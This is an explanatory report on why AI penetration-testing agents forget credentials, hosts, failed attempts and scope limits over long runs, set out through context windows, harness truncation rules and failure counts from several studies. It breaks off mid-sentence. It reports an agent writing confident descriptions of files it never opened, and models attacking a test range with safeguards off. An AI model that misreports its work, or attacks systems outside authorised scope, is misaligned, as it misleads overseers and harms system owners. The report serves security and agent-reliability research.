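# Loss of engagement state in long autonomous penetration tests

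## What a penetration-testing agent has to keep track of

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before attackers do. The work is slow, and skilled testers are scarce. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that puts the average test at 80 hours, with some taking several hundred. Since 2023, researchers have built AI agents for the job, in which a large language model picks a command, reads the result and picks the next one. An agent can run hundreds of commands in a run and lose track of what it has already found.

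An engagement is one penetration test against a defined set of targets, from the first scan to the final report. Throughout, the tester has to keep track of the engagement state, which consists of the hosts (machines on the network), the services running on them, credentials (passwords and their equivalents), open sessions, failed attempts, and the limits the customer set.

### How early findings feed later phases

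*Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008), a summary of testing guidance from the US standards institute NIST, divides a security assessment into planning, execution and post-execution. During planning, the testers and the client agree on the goals, the scope and the rules of engagement. The scope defines what the testers may test, and the rules of engagement define how they may test it (Penetration Testing Execution Standard, *Pre-engagement Interactions*). The testers carry out the attack during execution, then report their findings and recommend fixes during post-execution.

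*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the execution phase into four stages: reconnaissance (gathering information), enumeration (identifying services and possible entry points), exploitation (gaining access) and post-exploitation (raising privileges and moving to other machines). Testers usually search broadly at first and then follow a promising path in depth, but they go back and forth between the two because a success in one place gives them new things to enumerate.

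Each stage of a penetration test depends on what the earlier stages found. The tester uses the results of reconnaissance to work out which exploits, meaning attack methods for a particular weakness, could work and how to configure them. On Falafel, a retired practice machine that Deng and colleagues describe, a password in a web application's configuration file gives access to one user's account. That account's permissions expose a second user's password, and the second account can read the administrator's files, so a tester who loses either password cannot continue.

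On a larger target, the links can be far apart. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, point out that a decision may depend on one small fact from dozens of steps earlier, such as a database password or the existence of an internal network segment. That fact may not look important when the agent first finds it.

Conventional vulnerability scanners don't combine findings, so they can get by with very little state, unlike an agent that has to combine them. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, give the example of a scanner that finds a text file of account details in a shared folder but does not try those accounts elsewhere.

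### The kinds of engagement state

PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues' agent, has a database with five kinds of entry: hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities. Each entry has a time stamp and a link to the step that produced it. The database covers positive findings reasonably well, but it has no entry type for scope limits or failed attempts, both of which the table adds. The agent tracks failed attempts separately, as a success rate for each line of attack.

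| Kind of state | What it includes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Addresses, names, operating systems | The agent scans the network again, or asks for an address it already had |
| Services | Open ports (the numbered channels on which programs listen), software versions, settings | It repeats the port scan, or picks an exploit for the wrong version |
| Credentials | Usernames, passwords, scrambled passwords (hashes), login tickets | Logins fail, or it works to obtain the same password twice |
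| Sessions | Live connections to compromised machines, tunnels through one machine to another | It breaks in again, or runs a command on the wrong machine |
| Vulnerabilities | The weakness, what exploiting it requires, whether that has worked yet | A confirmed way in goes unused, or never reaches the final report |
| Failed attempts | The method, the target, the credentials in use at the time | It repeats the failure, and may lock users out of their accounts |
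| Scope limits | Permitted addresses, forbidden machines and methods | It attacks something the customer did not authorise |

Shen and colleagues illustrate the first two rows with short sample exchanges. In one, the model orders a full port scan during intelligence gathering and then orders the same scan again during vulnerability analysis. In the other, it identifies the target's address and operating system and later treats both as unknown. These examples do not show how often such failures occur.

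Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a record because they seem to produce nothing. But they take as much work as successes, and an agent that loses the record of one can usually recover it only by failing again. The record also has to include the conditions of each attempt. For example, "Login to the file server failed" is a poor note without the account and password. PentestGPT v2 reopens an abandoned line of attack when it finds a new password that might meet the requirements, which it can do only if it knows what was missing before. The original PentestGPT, a 2024 system in which a person ran the commands that the model proposed, kept an outline called a task tree for this purpose. According to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), the tree records what the agent has tried, what it has discovered and what it should explore next.

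Some failures also do damage, such as locking users out of their accounts. Many company networks lock an account after a few wrong passwords, so the tester must track how many guesses it has made on each one. In an example from Happe and Cito, a guess of "winter2022!" runs into the lockout policy when "winter2022" would have succeeded. dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, lists lockouts as a typical error of agents that track state badly, along with overwriting a network's settings without noting the earlier values. The tester must therefore also track its own changes to the target. NeuroSploit, the tool that dos Santos tests, records a setting's old value before changing it and afterwards confirms that it has restored that value. It also reads the lockout policy before guessing any passwords.

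Scope limits differ from everything else in the table because an agent can lose one without any command failing. If it loses a password, a login fails, but if it loses the rule that a certain machine is off limits, its next command against that machine may work. Happe and Cito address this by placing the same scenario text at the start of every prompt. The text gives the permitted address range, lists management addresses that the agent must not attack, and bans guessing passwords against live accounts.

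### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

That repetition is necessary because of how language models work. A model takes in text and returns text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one call. Deng and colleagues tested how three older models cope with long inputs: GPT-4o, with a window of 128,000 tokens, Claude 3 Sonnet, with 200,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one million.

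The model retains nothing about the engagement between calls. It has general knowledge from training, including a good deal about security tools, but any information it needs about the target network must be in the text of the next call. Shen and colleagues note that current models have no built-in means of managing working memory within or between sessions, so the software around the model has to manage it.

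That software, the harness, runs the model's commands, returns the output and determines what the model sees next. The transcript is the running record of the model's messages, commands and tool output. Dos Santos uses "harness" for a more ambitious system that also stores findings, checks authorisation before risky actions and verifies the model's claims, but a short script that passes text back and forth is also a harness.

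One turn of the agent loop goes like this:

1. The harness puts together the input, in the simplest case the standing instructions (goal, scope, rules) followed by the whole transcript so far.
2. The model returns a message, which normally includes a command to run.
3. The harness runs the command on the attacking machine and captures the output. Happe and Cito's prototype cuts off any command after ten minutes, so that one that never finishes cannot stall the run.
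4. The harness adds the message and the output to the transcript, and the next turn begins.

Some agents split the loop between a planner and an executor. In Happe and Cito's prototype, the planner maintains the task tree and chooses the next task, and the executor runs the commands for it. Each task is meant to be self-contained, so the planner has to include whatever the executor will need, such as a username and password.

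### How the state grows: an invented example

Suppose an engagement covers a web server, a file server and a database server. The customer allows no more than two password guesses per account.

| Turn | What happens | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A scan finds the three machines and what runs on them | 3 hosts, 5 services |
| 6 | A settings file on the web server contains the password of an account named "reports" | 1 credential |
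| 7–8 | That login fails on the file server and on the database server | 2 failed attempts |
| 9–33 | The agent probes the web application and finds no way in | About a dozen failed attempts |
| 34 | The file server admits the agent as a guest | 1 session |
| 39 | A document there names an administrator, "mkeller" | 1 username |
| 40 | The password from turn 6 opens mkeller's account on the database server | 1 credential, 1 session |

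The administrator had used one password twice. To exploit that at turn 40, the agent must remember the database server from turn 1, the password from turn 6, the name from turn 39 and the customer's limit on guesses, set before the first turn. It also needs the full details of the failed login at turn 8. If it recorded only that the password failed on the database server, it has a reason not to try the password there with the name from turn 39, which is the login that succeeds.

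Notes on all of this would fill perhaps half a page, but the transcript is far bigger. Suppose each turn adds 1,500 tokens, most of it tool output (this figure is invented, like the rest of the example). At turn 40 the harness sends 39 earlier turns, or 58,500 tokens, and over the forty calls it sends about 1.17 million. It sends the line with the password 34 times. Model providers can cache text that recurs at the start of every call, and Happe and Cito put their scenario text first partly to save money this way, but cached text still takes up room in the context window.

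At the same rate, the transcript would outgrow a 128,000-token window after 85 turns and a 200,000-token window after 133. The model's reasoning can degrade before that. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes this happening as long engagements fill the window with irrelevant tool output.

### The targets that researchers test on

Real engagements rarely yield usable data because the reports are confidential and the systems belong to customers, so researchers use practice targets instead. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these targets into five types, three of which matter most for studying lost state.

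Capture-the-flag challenges hide a "flag", a file or string with a unique identifier, and the agent succeeds by retrieving it. The XBOW set, for example, has 104 web challenges. Deng and colleagues put the typical length at one to three chained steps, so there is little state to lose. (The label is loose: Happe and Cito also apply it to whole practice machines.)

A single vulnerable machine from a collection such as HackTheBox or VulnHub requires a complete test, from the first scan to administrator control. The original PentestGPT evaluation used 13 of these machines, with 182 subtasks, an average of 14 per machine. Deng and colleagues give a range of 9 to 22. A subtask is a smaller unit than a chained exploitation step, so these figures do not mean that one machine requires a longer chain than a network does.

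Multi-host networks come closest to a company's real systems, and the standard one in this literature is GOAD, the Game of Active Directory. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation, with machines and users grouped into domains. GOAD has five Windows machines in three domains, with weaknesses planted throughout, and is maintained by the security firm Orange Cyberdefense. Tests usually assume a breach, so the agent starts inside the network and tries to gain control of the domains. Deng and colleagues say that successful attacks chain 5 to 10 steps across several hosts. dos Santos says that getting from first access to full control takes 3 to 7 techniques, each producing a credential, permission or ticket that the next one needs. The two ranges probably differ because one technique can take more than one step.

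The number of calls to the model grows much faster than the length of the chain. These are the median figures per task for PentestGPT v2 with GPT-5.2:

| Target | Typical length | Model calls | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW web challenges | 1–3 steps | 12 | 3.2 | $0.18 |
| Single machines | 9–22 subtasks | 87 | 42 | $4.20 |
| GOAD | 5–10 steps | 234 | 186 | $28.50 |

A chain on GOAD has at most ten steps and a run has 234 calls, so most calls cannot belong to any one chain. These calls are scans, dead ends, retries and attempts at other routes, and the agent has to retain the few facts that matter through all of them.

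The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in, so there is no designed chain of steps to count. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through it in every completed run with their safeguards off. Human testers also work on engagements that last weeks and span many sessions. Deng and colleagues list continuity between sessions among the problems that PentestGPT v2 leaves unsolved.

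## What counts as losing engagement state

Researchers have several names for this failure, including "session context lost", "context forgetting" and "clue forgetting". Some define it by its cause, such as old text dropping out of the context window, and others by its effect, such as a login that fails because the agent no longer has the password. The log of a run rarely shows the cause, but it does show the agent's actions, so a definition that different people can apply has to start from those actions.

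### A test on the transcript

An agent has lost engagement state when three things are true:

1. The agent established a result earlier in the run.
2. The result still holds.
3. A later action ignores or contradicts the result, and nothing has happened in the meantime to justify that.

A result counts as established if the tool output shows it plainly, such as an open port in a port scan, or if the model has stated it as a conclusion. A result that must be inferred does not count until the model has inferred it. Otherwise, every missed inference would count as a memory failure.

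An agent ignores a result when it takes an action that would make sense only if the result were unknown, such as scanning for ports it has already listed. This repeated discovery is one form of state loss. Not using a result doesn't by itself count as ignoring it, because an agent may know fifty things about a network and need only two of them for its next command. The final report also counts as an action, so an agent that confirms a vulnerability and then leaves it out of the report has lost state too.

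The reason for repeating a command has to be visible in the log. It can be a change in the target or in the agent's access or method, or evidence that the earlier result was wrong, such as a scan that timed out halfway. The model's own explanation, such as "scanning again to be thorough", isn't enough, because a model can give a plausible reason for nearly any command.

Someone other than the model has to apply the test to the complete log, which is often longer than the text that was in the model's context window. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Security* that the model cannot tell evidence that has left the window from evidence that never existed.

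The test misses some losses, so a count based on it is probably too low. For example, if an agent loses a password and never tries the login it was for, the log shows nothing wrong. Some of these missed losses will have decided the outcome of the run. The test also doesn't show why a loss happened. An agent that repeats a scan may have had the first result cut from its context window, overlooked it while it was still there, or received a bad summary of it.

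### Hard cases

If a web server restarts partway through an engagement, it may come back with different software or open ports, so its old scan is no longer reliable and scanning it again is sensible. Scanning every other machine again is not, because nothing has happened to them. Happe and Cito note that an agent's own exploit can crash its target, which may also rule out attacks that would otherwise have been possible. An agent that relies on the old scan after a crash is using a stale result, which is a different mistake from losing a good one.

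New credentials justify some repetition. A file server usually shows more to a named user than to a guest, so an agent that logs in with a new account should list the shared folders again. The new account doesn't change which ports are open, so repeating the port scan would still count as losing state. In the invented engagement above, the login at turn 40 differs from the failed login at turn 8 only in the username, which is enough to justify the new attempt.

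Retrying a tactic that has failed is harder to judge. One of Happe and Cito's runs includes a repeat that only looks like a loss of state. The agent had captured a password hash, but two cracking programs could not load it. The planner recorded that failure in its task tree and scheduled a second capture in a format the programs would accept. The second capture worked, and the agent cracked the password. Someone who saw only the commands would see the agent obtaining a hash it already had.

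Even an identical retry can be reasonable, because some attacks work only part of the time. Happe and Cito mention a well-known exploit that has a low chance of success even on a vulnerable machine. This justification is weak by the tenth identical attempt, but the agent may still remember all nine failures. If it writes "failed again" and carries on, it has kept the record of failure but is using it poorly. This is fixation, and it calls for a different remedy. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *MazeRunner*. They saw agents waste effort on one failed remote login after another, and they list getting stuck on one line of attack as a separate problem from forgetting. An observer can't tell the two problems apart when the agent repeats itself exactly and never mentions the earlier attempts.

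Noumi and colleagues ran into a different problem with Inspectra, a penetration-testing platform they built and run. A scan went normally until the agent began to write its report. There, its summary of the findings contradicted evidence that it had saved three phases before, and it gave confident descriptions of files that it had not opened. The run had produced no crash and no error message. When the team instrumented the system, they found that the whole scan had run as one long session and that the early evidence was no longer in the context window by the reporting phase.

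The findings that contradict recorded evidence are a clear case of state loss. The descriptions of unopened files are fabrication, because the agent had established nothing about those files that it could lose. If the list of opened files counted as part of the state, describing any other file would contradict it, but nearly every invention by a model would then be state loss, and models also invent things for other reasons. The missing evidence may still have caused both symptoms in this run, with the model filling a gap that it could not detect.

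Clues that an agent receives but never uses are the most contentious cases. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of flaws in the business rules of real applications, describes a run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 against Liferay, a platform for building websites. The agent used 50 of its 72 calls to guess plausible addresses on the site one at a time, although it had already received a response containing the useful clue, which concerned an internal host. The paper treats this as a failure to return to the evidence, combine it and act on it. That seems right, because nothing in the description shows that the model ever understood the clue. Guessing addresses is a poor choice for an agent that has understood the clue, but it doesn't contradict the clue. If the model had noted the host and later searched for it again, the run would count as state loss.

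Happe and Cito had three security experts review the logs and mark the accounts the agent compromised and its "leads", the vulnerabilities it detected but did not follow up. An agent might not follow up a lead because it forgot the lead, because it judged something else more promising, or because the run ended. The number of leads therefore measures how many detected vulnerabilities went unused, but it can't be converted into a rate of state loss.

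Their prototype also shows why the log must cover the whole system. If the planner leaves a recorded password out of a task, the executor may try to find it again. The executor's own transcript contains no error, because the executor never had the password. But the system did have it, and the customer's accounts still receive the extra login attempts.

### Accounts from people who ran the agents

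Shen and colleagues print an exchange in which a model asks for an address it already had. This clearly counts as losing engagement state, because the model itself had stated the address earlier. The exchange is an abridged illustration, though, and they do not identify the model or the run.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported a similar problem when hunting for bugs in its own source code. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes an early setup in which about 450 lines of instructions directed an AI agent through a seven-phase audit of one code repository in a single session. An hour in, the context window filled up and the model forgot bugs that it had "spent all morning tracking down". The two durations don't match, so this seems to be a summary of repeated experience rather than a measurement.

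This is state loss if the agent had confirmed a bug and then left it out of its findings, but a missing bug may be one the agent never found. Cloudflare also reports that a single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found between them, which would happen to some extent even with perfect memory. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), posted a month earlier, is more cautious. It estimates that one agent session can usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before the context window fills. The harness then replaces older text with a summary (compaction), "potentially discarding earlier findings that would have mattered".

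Cloudflare's experience applies only partly to penetration testing. An agent that forgets a bug in source code can reread the unchanged file, using some extra tokens, but an agent that forgets a password on a live network may have to break into a machine again, and the original way in may no longer work.

### Counting failed runs

The individual accounts give no rates. For those, someone has to read many failed runs and label each one. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, did this in the study that introduced the original PentestGPT. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, through the ordinary chat services. A certified penetration tester carried out exactly what the model proposed, even when it was plainly wrong, and reported the result back, until the model either succeeded or got stuck. The team then sorted the reasons for failure across 195 trials:

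| Cause of failure | All three models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 74 | 25 | 18 | 31 |
| Wrong or invented commands | 55 | 23 | 12 | 20 |
| Reached a deadlock | 45 | 19 | 10 | 16 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 40 | 13 | 9 | 18 |
| Misread source code | 37 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Could not build a working exploit | 34 | 11 | 15 | 8 |
| Sum of the six | 285 | 107 | 75 | 103 |

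Lost context is the most common cause of failure, found in 74 of 195 trials (38%). The counts for the six causes add up to 285, so many trials must have more than one label. The 195 trials may include some that succeeded, because 195 is the total for five attempts by each of three models at each of 13 machines. If so, lost context's share of failed trials was higher than 38%.

GPT-4 has the fewest cases of lost context, but it also has fewer failures of nearly every kind. Lost context makes up 23% of the failure labels for GPT-3.5, 24% for GPT-4 and 30% for Bard, so by this measure GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at keeping track of context.

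The team attributed the losses to the models' small context windows, which force the removal of older text. This is plausible for 2023, but it is an inference, because chat services do not show the user which earlier messages reach the model. The paper also gives GPT-4's window as 32,000 tokens in one place and 8,000 in another. The team saw a second problem, in which the models focused on the most recent task and neglected earlier discoveries. They say the two problems compound each other, which makes it hard to know which one ended a given trial.

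Three years later, an overlapping team, Deng and colleagues, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the paper that presents PentestGPT v2. They ran five existing systems (the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot, and Happe and Cito's prototype Cochise), each with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4), on web challenges, single machines and the GOAD network. They then sampled 200 traces of unsuccessful attempts, 40 per system, proportionally across the three benchmarks.

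Two researchers labelled the traces independently by open coding, which means that they developed the categories while reading instead of starting from a fixed list. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. The categories fall into two groups:

- Capability gaps, 42% of failures. The agent reasons correctly about the attack but fails to carry it out. Missing tools and wrong syntax make up 26%, and misread output and gaps in knowledge another 16%.
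- Complexity barriers, 58%. The agent has used its tools successfully earlier in the session but does not find its way through the task. This group consists of context forgetting (18%), premature commitment to one path (16%), a poor balance between exploring and exploiting (12%), and failures to link the stages of an attack (12%).

The percentages sum to 100, so each trace has one label, and 18% is about 36 traces. In the typical case of context forgetting, the agent finds a credential during reconnaissance but no longer has it when exploitation begins. It then has to find the credential again or fails to log in, and either outcome would count as state loss. But the last category overlaps with context forgetting, because Deng and colleagues write that its agents complete individual stages but lose state between them. If all of those traces belonged with context forgetting, its share would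 be 30%.

The 18% is also an average over different kinds of tasks. Complexity barriers as a group account for 79% of failures on GOAD but only about a third on the short web challenges. The paper does not split context forgetting by benchmark, but its share is presumably higher on the longer tasks.

One trace from the same paper shows how much the label depends on who assigns it. On Falafel, the practice machine described earlier, the original PentestGPT extracted the password hashes and tried to crack them, failing 47 times with various wordlists and rules. The administrator's hash has an unusual form that the site's login code mishandles, so a tester who recognises the form can get in without the password. PentestGPT never considered this. Deng and colleagues conclude that degraded context kept the model from re-examining the hash's form.

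Fixation would explain the run equally well. The attempts used different wordlists and rules, as they would if the agent knew the earlier ones had failed. The paper's own figures show that PentestGPT goes 12.4 steps down a path on average before it switches, against 5.1 for PentestGPT v2. The 2023 study found that the most frequent unnecessary suggestion across all three models was to guess passwords by brute force, with 235 cases against 81 for the next most frequent. A model with this tendency might well make 47 attempts even if it remembered all the earlier ones.

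Missing knowledge is another possible explanation. PentestGPT v2 solved Falafel after its document search, which the original lacks, brought up a page on hashes of this form. By the test above, the failed run is not a case of state loss, because the agent never established that the form of the hash mattered. A fairly easy experiment could separate the explanations by giving the same model the hash in a fresh session. If the model recognises the form, the long transcript probably got in the way; otherwise, the model lacked the knowledge from the start.

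Li and colleagues provide a third count, from newer practice machines. They ran their own system, MazeRunner, alongside PentestGPT v2 and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on ten HackTheBox machines released between February and April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 60 runs, 56 did not reach full administrator control, and the team labelled these by hand, allowing several labels per run. "Clue forgetting", which they define as the loss or overwriting of acquired intelligence in the context window, appears in 5 of Claude Code's 20 failed runs (25%), 4 of PentestGPT v2's 19 (21.1%) and 1 of MazeRunner's 17 (5.9%). Planning errors were more than twice as common as clue forgetting in all three systems.

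These numbers are too small to rank the systems with much confidence, and the labelers had built one of the systems. The definition is also weak because it refers to a mechanism inside the context window, which someone reading a log can only infer from what the agent does next.

| | Deng and colleagues, 2023 | Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 195 trials | 200 failed traces | 56 failed runs |
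| Label | Session context lost | Context forgetting | Clue forgetting |
| Runs with the label | 74 (38%) | About 36 (18%) | 10 (18%) |
| Labels per run | Often several | One | One or more |
| Targets | 13 practice machines | Web challenges, 13 practice machines, GOAD | 10 practice machines from 2026 |

The 38% and 18% figures measure different things, so the drop between them can't simply be read as three years of progress. If an agent loses a password, then issues a faulty command, then gets stuck, the 2023 scheme can give the run three labels, one of which is lost context. The 2026 scheme allows only one label, so the researchers have to choose. The share attributed to forgetting would therefore fall even if the agents behaved identically.

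Counting labels instead of trials lowers the 2023 figure to 74 of 285, or 26%, and removes more than half of the apparent drop. Moving the linking failures into context forgetting raises the 2026 figure to 30%. Depending on these choices, which are unrelated to the agents, the 2023 share is between 26% and 38% and the 2026 share is between 18% and 30%, so the ranges overlap.

In 2023 a person also relayed every command through a chat window, while most of the systems in the 2026 sample ran their own commands and some had software for tracking findings. The 2026 sample includes short web challenges, which lower the measured rate of any failure that takes time to develop. Forgetting may well have become rarer as context windows grew, but showing this would require tests with the same targets, harness and labelling rules, changing only the model. The match between the two 18% figures in the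 table is equally uninformative, because one scheme assigns a single label per run and the other allows several.

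## Records that fall out of the context window

Deng, Liu and colleagues blamed the lost context in their 2023 trials on small context windows, which forced older messages out. Eviction, the removal of older transcript text so that the rest fits, is the simplest way to lose engagement state, because the record is absent from the model's next input. It can also be calculated, because whether a record survives depends mainly on how much text the run has produced since and on what the harness does when the transcript no longer fits.

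### What fills the window

Most of the text in an agent's transcript is tool output. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a study of coding sessions, reports that tool results make up 79.4% of the conversation by size, compared with 12.7% for the model's own text and 7.9% for the user's. For web-search agents, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports a share of over 85% by the end of a run. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real use of recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

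None of these studies looked at penetration tests, but those probably produce at least as much tool output. Peng and colleagues ran 15 systems on 22 of the XBOW web challenges. They list directory scans, page source, command results and logs among the outputs that quickly lengthen the transcript. One of the systems, CTFSOLVER, tried a full range of user numbers on an administration page. The output of that single command was larger than the model's context window, and the session crashed.

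An agent crawling a production website can collect thousands of near-duplicate page states, according to *Beyond CTFs*, a DEF CON 34 poster by Goyal and Subramanian of the security company BugBase. Logins expire, the one-time security tokens in forms keep changing, and pages rewrite themselves in the browser, so the same page looks slightly different on each visit. Goyal and Subramanian built a harness that groups similar pages before the model reads them, and they report that it can remove "approximately 90% of redundant page states".

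That wording could mean that nine in ten page states are redundant or that the harness catches nine in ten of the redundant ones. The abstract doesn't identify the applications measured, and the figure is a share of page states, not tokens. It supports the claim that crawling real sites produces a lot of repeated text, but it can't be used to calculate how long a context window lasts.

Each failed attempt also adds a command and an error message to the context, much like those from the previous attempt. In Peng and colleagues' study, an agent called sub-agent averaged 801 tool calls in its successful runs on the hard challenges, and most of those calls were presumably dead ends.

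*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents in benchmark runs later used only 27% of the tokens in their tool outputs and used nothing from 36% of the outputs. The study counts a line as used when one of its values reappears in the agent's later messages, commands or reasoning. This measure probably understates usefulness in a penetration test, where an agent may rule out a page because it has no login form and never mention it again. The harness also has to choose what to cut before anyone knows which lines will matter.

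### What a harness does at the limit

By default, the Anthropic and OpenAI APIs, which agents normally use, don't drop the oldest text when the context window overflows. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, an input that exceeds the window returns an error on every Claude model, and only chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages on a rolling basis. Noumi and colleagues write that every mainstream provider keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest, but this describes some chat websites.

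By default, OpenAI's API also returns an error when the input exceeds the context window. *Module*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, lists an optional "auto" setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation. *Class Response.Truncation*, a page for another OpenAI library, describes the same setting as dropping items from the middle. In a forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, one user reports that "auto" started cutting at about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. This is a single report, but it is a reason to check what a setting does before relying on it.

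Because an oversized request normally fails, whoever writes the harness has to decide what to cut. Peng and colleagues collected the rules that penetration-testing agents use, and they vary a lot:

| Agent | What the harness cuts |
|---|---|
| CHYing | All but the latest 10 messages |
| H-Pentest | History beyond 6,400 tokens |
| HackSynth | The end of any long command output |
| AutoPentest | The middle of any shell output over 30,000 characters, leaving 3,000 at each end |
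| EnIGMA | Any output over a set number of lines, which it saves to a file with a notice to the model |
| SickHackShark | Most of the history at 50,000 tokens, except notes and pending tasks, with a harsher cut at 100,000 |

HackSynth and AutoPentest cut text before the model sees it. If a scan lists an open port in the part that AutoPentest removes, the complete log includes the port, but the model could not use it.

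CHYing's rule would drop records that the invented engagement from the first section needs. At turn 40 the model's context would contain turns 30 to 39 at most. Those include the guest session on the file server and the name "mkeller", but not the database server, the password from turn 6, or the two failed logins. The customer's limit on password guesses would stay in the context if the harness repeats it in the standing instructions.

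CHYing repeated its own operations on the complex challenges, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the 10-message rule. They also blame H-Pentest's limit for the agent's rapid decline on slightly harder tasks, but describe the limit as plain truncation in one place and as the trigger for a summary in another. Both explanations come from reading logs, and nobody reran either agent with only the limit changed. H-Pentest also has another problem, which is that its three planners give its executor conflicting suggestions.

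A harness can give a model less context than its window can hold. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), a study of attacks with nine or ten subtasks on a test network, used a reference of 45,000 tokens per call for input and output together, although one of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, has a 200,000-token window.

### Why the model does not notice

If the harness deletes whole messages, the remaining text reads like a complete but shorter conversation, with nothing to mark the missing part. In the invented engagement, a model whose context contains the name "mkeller" but no password will start looking for one. Each step is reasonable given the input, so neither the model nor the harness reports a problem.

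Some harnesses mark where they removed text. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that, by default, starts once the input passes 100,000 tokens. It clears the oldest tool outputs first, replacing each with a placeholder, and keeps the latest three, along with the model's commands and messages. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) describes a similar method called observation masking, in which the harness hides older outputs but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions.

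With this method, the context still shows that the model scanned the network and that the results were removed. The model can run the scan again. Having to do so still counts as state loss, but the record of what the model did remains accurate. A password in a cleared output stays in the context only if the model copied it into one of its own messages.

Anthropic reasons that Claude no longer needs older tool results once it has processed them. This assumption is riskier on a live network than in a source-code audit. Anthropic also offers an automatic warning shortly before clearing them, which lets Claude save notes, but only if the developer has given it a memory tool.

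Most models also can't track how close they are to the limit. Among Claude models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of the space left by default. Newer ones receive it only if they support an explicit budget and the developer sets one.

### Calculating how much a session keeps

Noumi and colleagues turn eviction into a formula. They divide a session into phases, such as reconnaissance or exploitation, and let phase $i$ add $\delta_i$ tokens to the transcript. The window holds $W$ tokens, of which the standing instructions and tool descriptions take $w_0$, so the effective window is $W_{\text{eff}} = W - w_0$. If the harness drops the oldest text first, the record of phase $i$ is still whole at phase $n$ as long as everything added since phase $i$ began fits:

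$$\sum_{j=i}^{n} \delta_j \le W_{\text{eff}}$$

Retention fidelity, written $\Phi_n$, is the fraction of the first $n$ phases that meet this condition. A value of 1 means that the records of all $n$ phases are still in the context window in full.

Their example has a 200,000-token window and a 12,000-token prefix, which leaves an effective window of 188,000 tokens. Each phase takes 28,000 tokens. Six phases take 168,000 tokens and fit, but seven take 196,000, so part of the first phase's record is lost by the time the seventh is complete. Fidelity is then 6/7, or 86%. It falls to 60% at ten phases and 30% at twenty.

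The formula treats a record as lost as soon as any part of it is gone. At phase 7 the overshoot is only 8,000 tokens, so 20,000 tokens of the first phase would remain. But the beginning of the run is lost first, and that is where an agent usually lists the machines and services it has found.

The same arithmetic shows what would help:

| Window | What the main session keeps from each phase | Phases that fit |
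|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | The full record, 28,000 tokens | 6 |
| 400,000 | The full record | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | The full record | 35 |
| 200,000 | A summary of 1,500 tokens | 125 |

In the last row, a separate short-lived agent carries out each phase and passes only a summary to the main session. Cutting a phase from 28,000 tokens to 1,500 in the main session multiplies the number of phases that fit by almost nineteen, while doubling the window roughly doubles it. The figure of 125 phases is a high estimate because it leaves out any text the main session writes. If the main session wrote 500 tokens per phase, the number would drop to 94. Each phase also has to fit in its own agent's window, and the summary has to include the facts that later phases need.

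Noumi and colleagues state that these are predictions of a model with assumed inputs. They did not measure how many phases their own platform, Inspectra, retains.

### Phases of unequal size

If every phase takes at least 28,000 tokens, a 188,000-token space can hold at most six complete records, whether the harness removes the oldest text first or drops the middle of the conversation. The choice only affects which phases are missing. Making room for more phases requires shortening their records, either by summarizing them or by hiding tool output. If about an eighth of each phase is the agent's own text, as in the coding sessions, a harness that hides old outputs could keep that text for roughly 50 phases, though without the scan results.

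The assumed phase size of 28,000 tokens is less certain. Noumi and colleagues call it modest, and their settings suggest that it is. Inspectra allows each reconnaissance agent up to 60 turns. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, the average step in Claude sessions added 2,800 tokens when the transcript held 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and 1,600 when it held 64,000 to 128,000. At those rates, 60 turns would add between 96,000 and 168,000 tokens. An agent that used all 60 turns in one session could fill most of the window in a single phase.

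Steps also vary widely in size. In the shorter of those two ranges, the median step added 951 tokens, but one step in a hundred added 27,300 or more, about as much as a whole phase in the worked example. PentestGPT v2 made a median of 234 model calls per task on the GOAD network, so if its step sizes varied similarly, a typical run would include two or three steps this large.

To see what unevenness does, take ten phases that average 28,000 tokens and the same 188,000-token effective window. Suppose that one phase, a crawl of a large website, takes 154,000 tokens and the other nine take 14,000 each:

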